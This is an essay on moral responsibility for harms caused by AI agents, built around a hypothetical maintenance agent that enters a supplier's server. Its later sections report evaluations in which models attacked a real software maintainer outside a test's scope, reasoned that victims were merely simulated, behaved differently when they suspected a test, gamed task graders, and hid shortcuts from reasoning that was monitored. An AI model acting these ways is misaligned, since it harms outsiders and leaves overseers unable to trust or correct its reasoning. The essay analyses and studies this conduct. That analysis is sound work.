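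If the firm borrowed this rule, the record of its repair might end like this (a real sign-off would include an email address):

```
Assisted-by: RepairAgent:model-3 sparse
Signed-off-by: Elena Brandt
```

The first line names the AI agent, its model and a program that checks code for errors. The second names the engineer, who would now have to answer for the repair even though she hadn't thought of it.

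The developers argued about what the first line should say. Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that David Alan Gilbert suggested "Generated-by", while Sasha Levin preferred the existing tag "Co-developed-by". That tag normally requires the co-developer to sign off too, so Levin had to specify that a model should not. Others proposed "Assisted-by", which avoids the difficulty by making the model sound less like an author. "Assisted" is probably an understatement for a repair that no engineer had managed to find, but the rule still works because the human's duties don't depend on how much the model contributed.

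The reasons for naming the model also differ from those in the mathematicians' dispute. Kees Cook thought the information would help anyone who needed to find every change a particular tool had made. Steve Rostedt wanted to spot patterns in the bugs a tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart mentioned copyright problems. Jakub Kicinski objected that a permanent tag was "just free advertising" for the tools. The rest of the argument was mostly about tracing faults, which gives people a reason to record a model's contribution even if they think it deserves no credit.

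Rostedt suggested documenting that the sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it. Al Viro said that for any change "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning". This requirement is very close to answerability in Shoemaker's sense. David Hildenbrand worried that submitters who couldn't explain their code would pass his questions to the tool that wrote it. The human would then only relay the tool's answers, and the separation between author and answerer would be merely formal.

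Levin argued that the human is ultimately responsible because "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do". An AI agent could easily send one, however, and a later version of the kernel documentation forbids assistants from sending anything themselves. An assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, state what it could not check, and leave the result for a human to review.

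The two tags would help the supplier less. They record who contributed to the code and who vouches for it, but the intrusion happened during a test. Neither tag shows that the AI agent entered another company's server, or who gave it the means to do so.

### A constitution addressed to the model

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have, comes close to the ambitious version of the view. It lists "several Claude models" among its authors. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to take ownership of its behaviour and mistakes, and describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude.

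The introduction to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains that the document is written primarily for Claude and uses words normally reserved for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Such words belong to what Watson called aretaic appraisal. But Anthropic uses them largely for practical reasons. It expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, and it thinks that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. Asking a model to regard its conduct as its own may be a sensible way to train it, but it is weak evidence that the conduct is its own in the sense of attributability.

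Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not behave as the constitution intends. It promises to be open about such departures, for example in its system cards, the reports that describe its models. This promise to explain concerns answerability, but the supplier in the maintenance case would also want somebody to repair its server. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

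### What has to be in place

The separation view is useful only if someone can answer for what the model does. That requires an identified human or firm with real power to check or refuse the model's actions, and a record of who did what.

The first requirement can be met while the second fails. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hires a team of AI agents in place of staff, gives them initial instructions, and leaves them to work without human oversight. One agent uses patent databases to develop a prototype and may have infringed other inventors' rights. The founder is easy to identify but never saw the agent's decision. Holding the founder vicariously liable could be difficult, since the agents are autonomous and have no legal personhood. It would be fair to criticise the founder for setting up the company this way, but that criticism concerns the founder's choice,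 not the agent's.

The engineer in the maintenance case had more power than the founder, since she could have rejected the plan, though the plan didn't list the machines the test would involve. If she could have asked for the list, she had a real opportunity to prevent the intrusion. But if the AI agent chose the machines only after she approved the plan, and she couldn't see or stop what it was doing, her approval gave her very little control. Naming her as the accountable party would then protect the firm and the developer more than the supplier.

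People may also be able to check a model's work and not do so. The computer scientist William Kretschmer helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), he reports that at least 12 of the 42 papers he had to review were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. The people who submitted one of them confirmed that a model had written all of it and that they had never read it. They wanted to find out whether it would get past human referees, and they planned to train their system on the referees' comments. They could have checked everything, and they were formally answerable for every line.

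The conference required authors to disclose their use of AI, but Kretschmer considers the policy too vague to have been of much use, and authors who broke it were rarely disciplined. His own essay shows what a better record might look like. In it, he names the model he used and lists its tasks, which included finding legal precedents, finding words he could define but not remember, and helping with the bibliography. He also states that humans wrote all of the text.

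Deciding how much to record is hard. The kernel developers wondered whether code completion counted, and Rostedt suggested that people should disclose AI use whenever the AI creates an algorithm for them. That threshold would be reasonable for the repair. For the intrusion, the firm would need a log of the agent's actions and permissions, because the important decision may have been somebody's change to a setting weeks earlier.

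### Smith's objection

The ambitious version has a problem that better records can't solve. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, counts Smith among those critics of Watson who think attributability is all there is to responsibility. Smith prefers to call it answerability, because on her account an act can belong to someone for moral appraisal only if it makes sense to ask that person to justify it. It makes no sense to ask people to justify their height, so "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause.

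Smith's best evidence is the way people withdraw criticism. Someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting his friend Bill in hospital after a terrible accident, then learns that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and takes it back. The disorder explains Joe's absence just as well as cowardice would have. Smith thinks the critic takes it back because the absence no longer seems to reflect Joe's own judgement about what he had reason to do.

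If the firm calls its AI agent reckless, it may mean only that the agent is dangerous, as an engineer might call a bridge unsafe. In that case, the firm has not attributed the intrusion to the agent in the strong sense. If the firm means more than that, then on Smith's account the agent can properly be asked why it thought the intrusion was justified. The firm can't answer that question in the agent's place. Similarly, a man can explain why his colleague lied, and can apologise for having trusted him, but he can't justify the lie as if it were his own.

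Watson's case of the abused criminal, which a defender might cite, doesn't refute Smith. The criminal's crimes are his own although his accountability is in doubt. But by "answerable" Smith means only that a demand for justification would make sense, and she allows that nobody may be in a position to make it. She can say that the criminal is answerable for his crimes and that people hesitate to blame him because they are unsure whether they have the standing to do so.

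The better reply is to accept Smith's point. The separation view requires humans to be accountable, but it allows the model to be answerable too. Smith's account concerns moral responsibility, and she allows in a footnote that legal punishment may have further conditions, which would belong to a separate, legal kind of responsibility. Compensation is even further from moral blame than punishment is. When an employer pays for an employee's negligence, it doesn't follow that the employee had no reasons to give. Similarly, the AI agent could be answerable for entering the server and the engineer for approving a plan that listed no machines, while the firm owed the supplier money.

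A defender who gives this reply can no longer say that humans take on the model's moral responsibility, only that they answer for their own decisions and have duties of repair that the law or their role gives them. If the supplier wants whoever broke in to recognise that the intrusion was wrong, the firm can't do that on the agent's behalf. If the agent can produce plausible justifications but none of them influenced what it did, then on Smith's account the intrusion was never attributable to it, and the defender could call the agent the author only in the causal sense. Either way, the firm would still have a duty to compensate the supplier, and the engineer would still have a duty to review what she signs.

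## The view that whoever is the author must answer

On the third view, accountability has to follow authorship, so humans can't be accountable for an act whose real author is a machine. Compensating the supplier does not count as answering for the intrusion. The AI agent chose to enter the server, and if no human directed that choice or could have foreseen it, blaming the engineer means blaming her for what the agent did.

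The argument relies on the view, held by most philosophers, that a person is to blame for an outcome only if she had some control over whether it happened (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, that it might happen (the knowledge condition). Someone making this argument only has to show that everyone around the machine fails to meet at least one of these conditions, not that the machine is to blame.

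### Matthias on learning machines

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from the premise that people are responsible for an act only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among alternatives.

His next premise is that instructions normally determine who controls a machine. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and by using the machine as instructed she accepts responsibility for the results. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

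Nobody can write such a manual for a learning machine. Programmers used to write every statement of a program and could find and correct each error. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can only test it and watch what it does. If it also learns while in use, it improves by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to get better. Matthias adds that human supervision can't restore control when the machine knows more than its supervisor or works too fast. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, where requiring a pathologist to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose.

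In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that the machine is the author of such behaviour, though only in the causal sense, and that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for it.

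Matthias's argument depends mostly on the knowledge condition, since the manufacturer lacks control mainly because he can't predict what the lift will do. But Matthias asks too much in requiring people to predict the particular event. He dismisses statistical knowledge of how often lifts perform badly, yet a manufacturer who knows that his lifts will sometimes strand people can decide whether to fit an override. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Likewise, the engineer in the maintenance case could not have known which server the AI agent would enter, but she could have foreseen that an agent free to choose its own test machines might choose one that belonged to someone else. The argument shows at most that nobody is responsible for the particular choice, so somebody may still be responsible for leaving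 that choice to the agent.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) relies more on control. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has identified them correctly and understood its orders. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they don't justify the killing. A human who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

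Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks people owe their enemies at least this much, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then argues that nobody qualifies:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Even without a warning, an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
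- **The commander.** If the weapon were merely inaccurate, the officer who ordered its use would be responsible, as he is when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. But this weapon chooses its own targets. His orders influence what it does without determining it, so at some point it becomes unfair to hold him responsible.
- **The machine.** Responsibility makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that people who had punished an innocent machine would feel they had seriously wronged it. Such a machine would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death.

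Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to be responsible for them. The comparison shows that he worries more about control than prediction. A child assassin may kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. The commander who sends the child then knows fairly well what will happen but, according to Sparrow, doesn't control it, because the child could do something else. Sparrow admits that what "could" means for a machine "must remain somewhat mysterious".

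But the comparison with child soldiers weakens Sparrow's argument. Most people would hold a commander who sent armed children into a village responsible for the deaths, even though the children made their own choices. He gave up control that he had a duty to keep. Sparrow could reply that the commander is responsible only for sending the children, not for each killing. Even then, the victims' relatives would have a serious accusation to make against him. Marcus Schulzke also rejects Sparrow's conclusion in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to decide who is responsible.

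### Danaher's retribution gap

A victim who has received full compensation may still want somebody punished. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that robots will often leave this wish unsatisfied. When something causes serious harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it, and as robots cause more harm, people will look to the robots or their makers. But robots lack the moral capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and they act too independently for their makers to deserve it. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but nobody deserves the punishment.

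Danaher holds that a person deserves punishment only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. This makes a gap in punishment harder to close than a gap in compensation. Lawmakers can make a company pay for harm it could not have foreseen, or pay victims out of an insurance fund, but they can't make anyone deserve punishment by passing a law. If the engineer was slightly careless about the test machines, the supplier might recover its losses from her firm and still have nobody to punish.

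The evidence that people want someone to blame is fairly good. Danaher cites research showing that people readily see agency where there is none, that they punish those who break a group's norms even at a cost to themselves, and that they base punishments more on blameworthiness than on deterrence. It doesn't follow that anyone ought to satisfy this wish, and *A night that never grows dark for the lightning* questions the move from what people want to what is right. Danaher doesn't object to robots, and he presents the gap as a mismatch with social consequences. One obvious danger is that people will want to punish the engineer because she was the nearest human.

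### Keeping such systems out of use

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Killing enemy soldiers wrongs them if nobody is responsible for their deaths, and blaming the commander anyway would be unfair to him. Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to abandon that requirement because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and a country that keeps humans involved would be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

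Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines, because people won't do without their abilities. Almost twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". He seems to be describing a failure to hold responsible people to account more than a shortage of them.

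The case against deployment also depends on how much it matters that somebody is to blame. Sparrow's premise is plausible for killing in war but much less so for lifts or software repairs. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have pointed out that bridges sometimes collapse when nobody is to blame, and that people accept this if the builders took every reasonable precaution. The maintenance firm could make the same argument about its AI agent if it had taken such precautions.

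### Making the machine answer

The other conclusion is that if the machine is the author, the machine should answer. Daniel Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) takes this view. It draws on accounts like Shoemaker's, which divide responsibility into several kinds, and argues that people can hold machines responsible in some of these ways but not all. On such an account, a sanction is a kind of correction. The developer might retrain the AI agent to ask before it enters an unlisted machine, and the firm might take away its network access. The agent could also do some of the repair itself by reporting the intrusion and helping the supplier secure its server.

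Trystan Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, objects to Thomas Hellström's similar proposal that systems trained by reward and penalty might respond to something like praise and blame. Goetze argues that retraining a model, like retraining a dangerous dog, manages its behaviour, whereas blame treats its target as a member of the moral community who can recognise a wrong. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) adds that something can be responsible only if others' reactions can affect it physically or mentally. The chapter leaves open whether a machine might one day meet this condition. Whether present-day models meet the conditions for attributability is a separate dispute. Correction is still worth doing, but it falls to the developer and the firm, so in practice this proposal returns most of the work to humans.

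Legal personhood would give the machine more means to answer for what it does. In *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, which he hoped would avoid the mind-body problem. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and bring tort claims, mainly to promote peace rather than accountability. They argue that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would otherwise each have reason to disable the other first, and that trade would give both sides something to lose.

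An AI system with property could also pay for its wrongs. The supplier could seek repair by collecting damages from the agent's earnings, and the agent could be sanctioned by losing money or the right to trade. Sparrow had already imagined fining a weapon that earned wages, but he doubted that this would punish the weapon unless it suffered. His objection matters less for Salib and Goldstein, because compensation doesn't require the payer to suffer, and a fine can deter any system that plans ahead and needs money for its goals. But it is serious for anyone who hopes that personhood would close Danaher's retribution gap.

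The practical difficulties are larger. An AI agent that started work last week has no savings, so somebody, probably the firm, would have to fund or insure it. Bryson and two legal scholars warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. If a company could hand its riskiest work to an agent with an almost empty account, the supplier would be worse off than under a rule that made the company pay. It is also unclear who the legal person would be when thousands of copies of one model are running at once, and a fine on the copy that entered the server might have no effect on the others.

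### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that "the" responsibility gap is really at least four problems with different causes. They list these gaps:

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame for a harm, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system. This is close to what Shoemaker calls answerability.
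- **Public accountability.** Citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor built the system and won't disclose how it works.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who build and use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or they lack the ability or the motivation to fulfil it.

Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created even this gap, since bureaucracies and large companies have long produced harms for which no individual was clearly to blame. They also think it too simple to hold only the person closest to the machine responsible. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the legal process focused on the operator in the car, who had failed to intervene. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished features on public roads, and the state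 had allowed it to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair, at least at first sight, to attribute some moral culpability to both Uber and the state.

Their own remedy is a form of "meaningful human control" with two requirements. The whole arrangement of people and machines must respond to the relevant human reasons. For each important action, at least one person must also understand what the system can and can't do, and be able to answer for that action. An engineer who knew that the AI agent picked its own test machines, and who could restrict its choice, would meet the second requirement, but one who saw only a summary of the plan would not.

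### People who answer without being to blame

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling for the driver to shrug and say the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the parents an answer, even if all he can say is that he took care and is sorry. In general, a person is "strictly" answerable for a harm if she caused it or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

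Many people meet this condition when an AI system causes harm. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol's software makes a car speed up when it mistakes a gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. Together, the software and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must the testers, regulators and designers who contributed. One person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are responsible too.

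This is a good reply to Sparrow's assumption that an autonomous agent's choice excludes everyone else. But it creates a new difficulty, as Kiener acknowledges, because it isn't feasible to make everyone answer, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone could volunteer to take responsibility, which would make it fair to start with that person.

His account deals less well with the complaint that nobody is to blame. Kiener asks why anyone would still need blame if people answered properly, and he allows blame when their answers reveal a fault. But Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. The people who answer on Kiener's account can also explain only their own conduct. The engineer can tell the supplier what she checked, but not why the AI agent treated entering the server as permitted.

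Goetze starts from a similar intuition but asks what people should do rather than whether they are answerable. Suppose a child angrily pours gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents didn't do it and may not be at fault, yet people expect them to apologise and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would misunderstand something about being parents. Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins, and it gives people reasons to take responsibility even when they are not to blame.

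Developers are entangled with their systems in this way because they choose the training data and the reward and decide when training is finished. When a system causes harm, its developers should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where they can, and change the system. Goetze thinks they may also take some credit for its successes, like proud parents, although it is disputed whether credit and blame should follow the same rule.

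The gravy case is a counterexample to the claim that only the author can answer. The child is the author of the mess, but the parents must still respond. Sparrow used parents for the opposite purpose, but their children had grown up and left home. A model is more like the child at the table if its developer can retrain it and the firm can change its permissions at any time. Goetze's account seems wrong, though, to make the duty to respond stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, because that would demand less of a developer who didn't care about the job. The power to prevent and repair harm is a better basis for the duty.

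### What a rule that humans answer would close

A rule that humans answer for what AI systems do would only partly close the culpability gap. Depending on how statutes assign liability, it can guarantee that the supplier receives compensation. But it can't make a careful engineer blameworthy, and people who treat her as blameworthy anyway are making her a scapegoat. If everyone took proper care, it is better to leave the gap open.

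The rule does more for moral accountability, because it gives the supplier somebody to ask. The engineer can give her reasons for approving the plan, and with good logs she can reconstruct what the AI agent did. But if nobody can find out why the agent did it, naming her doesn't close that part of the gap.

Public accountability depends partly on which humans the rule names. If the software paid out a state's welfare benefits and the rule named only the contractor, citizens might still get no explanation from the officials who chose to rely on the software. The rule would have to name those officials, and they would need a right to see how the system worked.

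Active responsibility is the hardest to judge because it concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Someone who expects to answer for an intrusion has a reason to ask which machines a test will involve. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that liability without fault can draw attention away from prevention, that it does nothing about risky conduct that causes no provable harm, and that a rich company may simply pay. The rule closes this gap only if it changes how people design and check these systems.

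## Whether an act can be attributed to a present-day model

The ambitious version of the separation view holds only if the intrusion belongs to the AI agent in the way that the crimes of Watson's criminal belong to him. Philosophers can debate whether this is possible for any machine. Since the autumn of 2026 there has also been evidence about how particular models behave, but using it requires knowing what to look for.

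### Signs that an act is the agent's own

People's values show in what they give weight to across many situations, including those where this requires a sacrifice. We learn little about a builder from one careless afternoon, but if he skimps on every job, whoever the client is, the skimping reflects what he is like. So if an act fits a stable pattern, that counts in favour of attributing it to the agent.

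A thermostat is stable too, so the pattern must also work through reasons. The best-known account is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask how the process that actually led to an act, which they call the mechanism, would have responded to different reasons. The mechanism must be receptive, meaning that it recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern that includes some moral ones. It must also be reactive, meaning that it can act on the reasons it recognises. Reactivity requires only that, in some possible situation, the same mechanism would respond to a good reason to do otherwise by doing otherwise.

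Fischer and Ravizza wrote about the kind of responsibility that makes praise and blame fitting, which is closer to accountability. But their conditions also matter for attribution, at least on Smith's account, because it makes no sense to ask for a justification from something that can't respond to reasons.

It also matters whether the reasons a model gives are the ones it acted on, since a model will produce a justification for almost anything if asked.

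### The UK institute's replays

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

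There is little doubt that the model was the causal author of the attack. The institute's decisions explain only why the model could reach the maintainer, while the model's own search explains why it went after this person and why it attacked an outsider when its target was a simulated network.

It is less clear whether the attack can be attributed to Mythos 5, because the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An actor who shoots a colleague with a gun he believes holds blanks makes a terrible mistake, but he doesn't show contempt for the colleague's life. If Mythos 5 made a similar mistake, the attack may show only that it was wrong about the facts.

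In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute tested this excuse by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. The model continued for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the replies to its commands, so its actions had no effect outside the test. The researchers ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits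 of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Most of the other models in the replays showed a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The gap depends partly on the question. For the two OpenAI models and Mythos 5.1, it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

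### Could the model have stopped?

Mythos 5 does fairly well by Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity. It mostly stopped when its summary included an instruction to stop, so it was able to stop. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. On that principle, the model could have stopped because of the harm but didn't, like a person who does something they know is wrong.

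Alfred Mele's objection uses the example of a man whose fear of going outside keeps him from his daughter's wedding next door. He would leave if his house caught fire, but it doesn't follow that he could have left for the wedding. The objection is persuasive here because a plain instruction stopped most of the attacks, while 16 pieces of information about a real victim stopped none. This suggests that during the task the model responded much more to orders than to harm. But the researchers varied only how clear the harm was, not how serious, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some moral reason would have stopped the model.

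Receptivity depends on whether answering a question and carrying out a task involve the same mechanism. If they do, Mythos 5 recognised a moral reason and acted against it. If they don't, the part of the system that recognised the reason wasn't the part that attacked, and its good answers are no more relevant than a bystander's. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks, although they lacked the training details needed to check this. If they are right, that would be evidence that the mechanisms are different.

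Another of their results suggests the opposite. In the 25 runs with all 16 additions, they interrupted the model after every turn to ask about the maintainer. As the model continued with the task, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. So the task affected the answers, which is hard to explain if the two are separate and looks more like a person talking himself into something.

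Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all in support of the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which human programmers' projects often have too. Another was that the timestamps were from 2026, which was the actual year. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive is probably to finish the task.

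The best evidence for attributing the attack to Mythos 5 in the strong sense is that its errors all happened to permit what it was already doing. Random errors would excuse it more. Similarly, if a landlord always finds some reason to believe that the tenants he evicts will be fine, his mistakes don't excuse him, because they show how little the tenants matter to him.

### How stable the pattern is

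Replaying one incident tests a model in only one situation, so the institute also built 100 different simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models ranged from 0% to 8%. When Mythos 5 did not try, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. Claude Opus 5 was more likely to reason that the attack was harmful or against the rules.

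So the pattern in Mythos 5 is stable, at least within hacking exercises, which are all that Järviniemi and colleagues studied. That is a serious limit, because a character trait like generosity has to show up in different settings, such as home and work.

Good behaviour is even harder to attribute. Newer Claude models attacked much less, but they also reasoned much more often that they might be in a test of whether they act as their developers intend. They may have held back because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 reasoned this way in only 2% of runs, so its conduct is better evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect one. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is harder to interpret than that of either, because in 89% of its runs it concluded that the results of its commands were fabricated.

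Models do respond precisely to some reasons. *why do models task game* examines cases in which models get credit for a task without doing it as intended. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success earned points, so the behaviour was not a crude habit. But these considerations all bear on getting credit, and a system that responded only to them would fail Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of some receptivity to moral reasons. On Shoemaker's account, it might still have a character that can be criticised, as a psychopath does.

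Together, these results support the view that Mythos 5 prioritizes finishing the task over the interests of people in the way. They don't support attributing malice to it, or even ordinary human indifference, because the same model gives weight to those people's interests when asked about them directly.

### Stated reasons and actual ones

Most of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. Järviniemi and colleagues concede that they can't verify it, though they could not have understood the incident without it. A training run at Google shows why the concern is serious. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small run, not part of any production model, in which training pressure against shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. (A shortcut here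 is a way of scoring well without doing what the task was meant to require.)

By the end of training, words associated with shortcuts had become 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts had become 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

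The reasons a model gives can reveal something about why it acted, even when they are incomplete. The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run. People also give unreliable accounts of their reasons, and nobody concludes from this that they have no values. In a famous experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

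The Google result shows that a model isn't necessarily innocent just because its reasoning doesn't mention wrongdoing. If a model enters a server and its reasoning contains nothing about permission, the thought may have played no part, or training may have taught the model not to write it down. Overly elaborate reasoning can also mislead. OpenAI found that by the end of some capabilities training, its model speculated so much about how it was being tested and scored that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a test.

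A better method, used in the replays, is to change a consideration and see whether the conduct changes. With 16 additions, Mythos 5 typically acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked as often as before. So the attack probably didn't depend on its claim that the maintainer was simulated, although the model sometimes reached that conclusion again along the way. The instruction not to attack did change the conduct, so whether attacking was prohibited was one of the model's actual reasons. The maintenance firm could test its own agent in the same way by replaying the task with a note that the server belonged to a supplier.

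### Values that somebody else put there

Even if a model met all these conditions, one might object that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 its priorities, so the attack expresses Anthropic's work and not the model's values. Derk Pereboom developed the most careful argument of this kind in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) to show that nobody deserves blame if earlier causes determine everything people do. In each of his four cases, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum acts in character, nobody forces him, and he can respond to reasons.

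1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and make him reason selfishly at the time of the murder.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and this leads him to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community trained him so rigorously as a child that he became selfish before he could resist.
4. Plum grew up in the ordinary way, in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

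Most people think Plum is not to blame in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him blameworthy, so he isn't to blame in the fourth case either. Michael McKenna replies that the argument can also be reversed. If an ordinary person can be to blame in a determined world, and the cases are alike, then Plum may be to blame even in the first case. Others say Plum is hardly acting at all in the first case, because somebody else is doing his thinking.

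Whoever is right, Pereboom's argument is about deserved blame, which belongs with accountability. We could still accurately call the second Plum selfish, whoever made him that way. Similarly, the childhood of Watson's criminal explains his cruelty without making it somebody else's. So the fact that a developer shaped a model's values doesn't by itself show that the values aren't the model's.

History may also matter if an agent's current values replaced earlier ones. Mele imagines a relaxed philosopher, Beth, whose dean has her brainwashed overnight into sharing the values of her tireless colleague Ann. It would be odd to credit Beth with the diligence she shows the next morning, mainly because the brainwashing erased values she already had. A model's first training erases no existing values, so the comparison fits later retraining better.

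In some ways, training gives a developer more power over a model than upbringing gives the family in Pereboom's third case. Children want things before anyone teaches them values, they resist, and as adults they can revise what they learned. A developer can rerun part of training thousands of times and keep whatever scored best, which no parent can do with a childhood. A deployed model usually has fixed weights, so it can revise its views within a task but can't carry the change into the next one.

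In another way, developers have much less power than Pereboom's neuroscientists, who intended the murder. Anthropic did not intend Mythos 5 to attack a stranger. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training favoured models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let them complete the task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during training. Nobody would need such measurements if developers simply chose the traits. The attack is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic values, though that alone doesn't make the values behind it the model's own.

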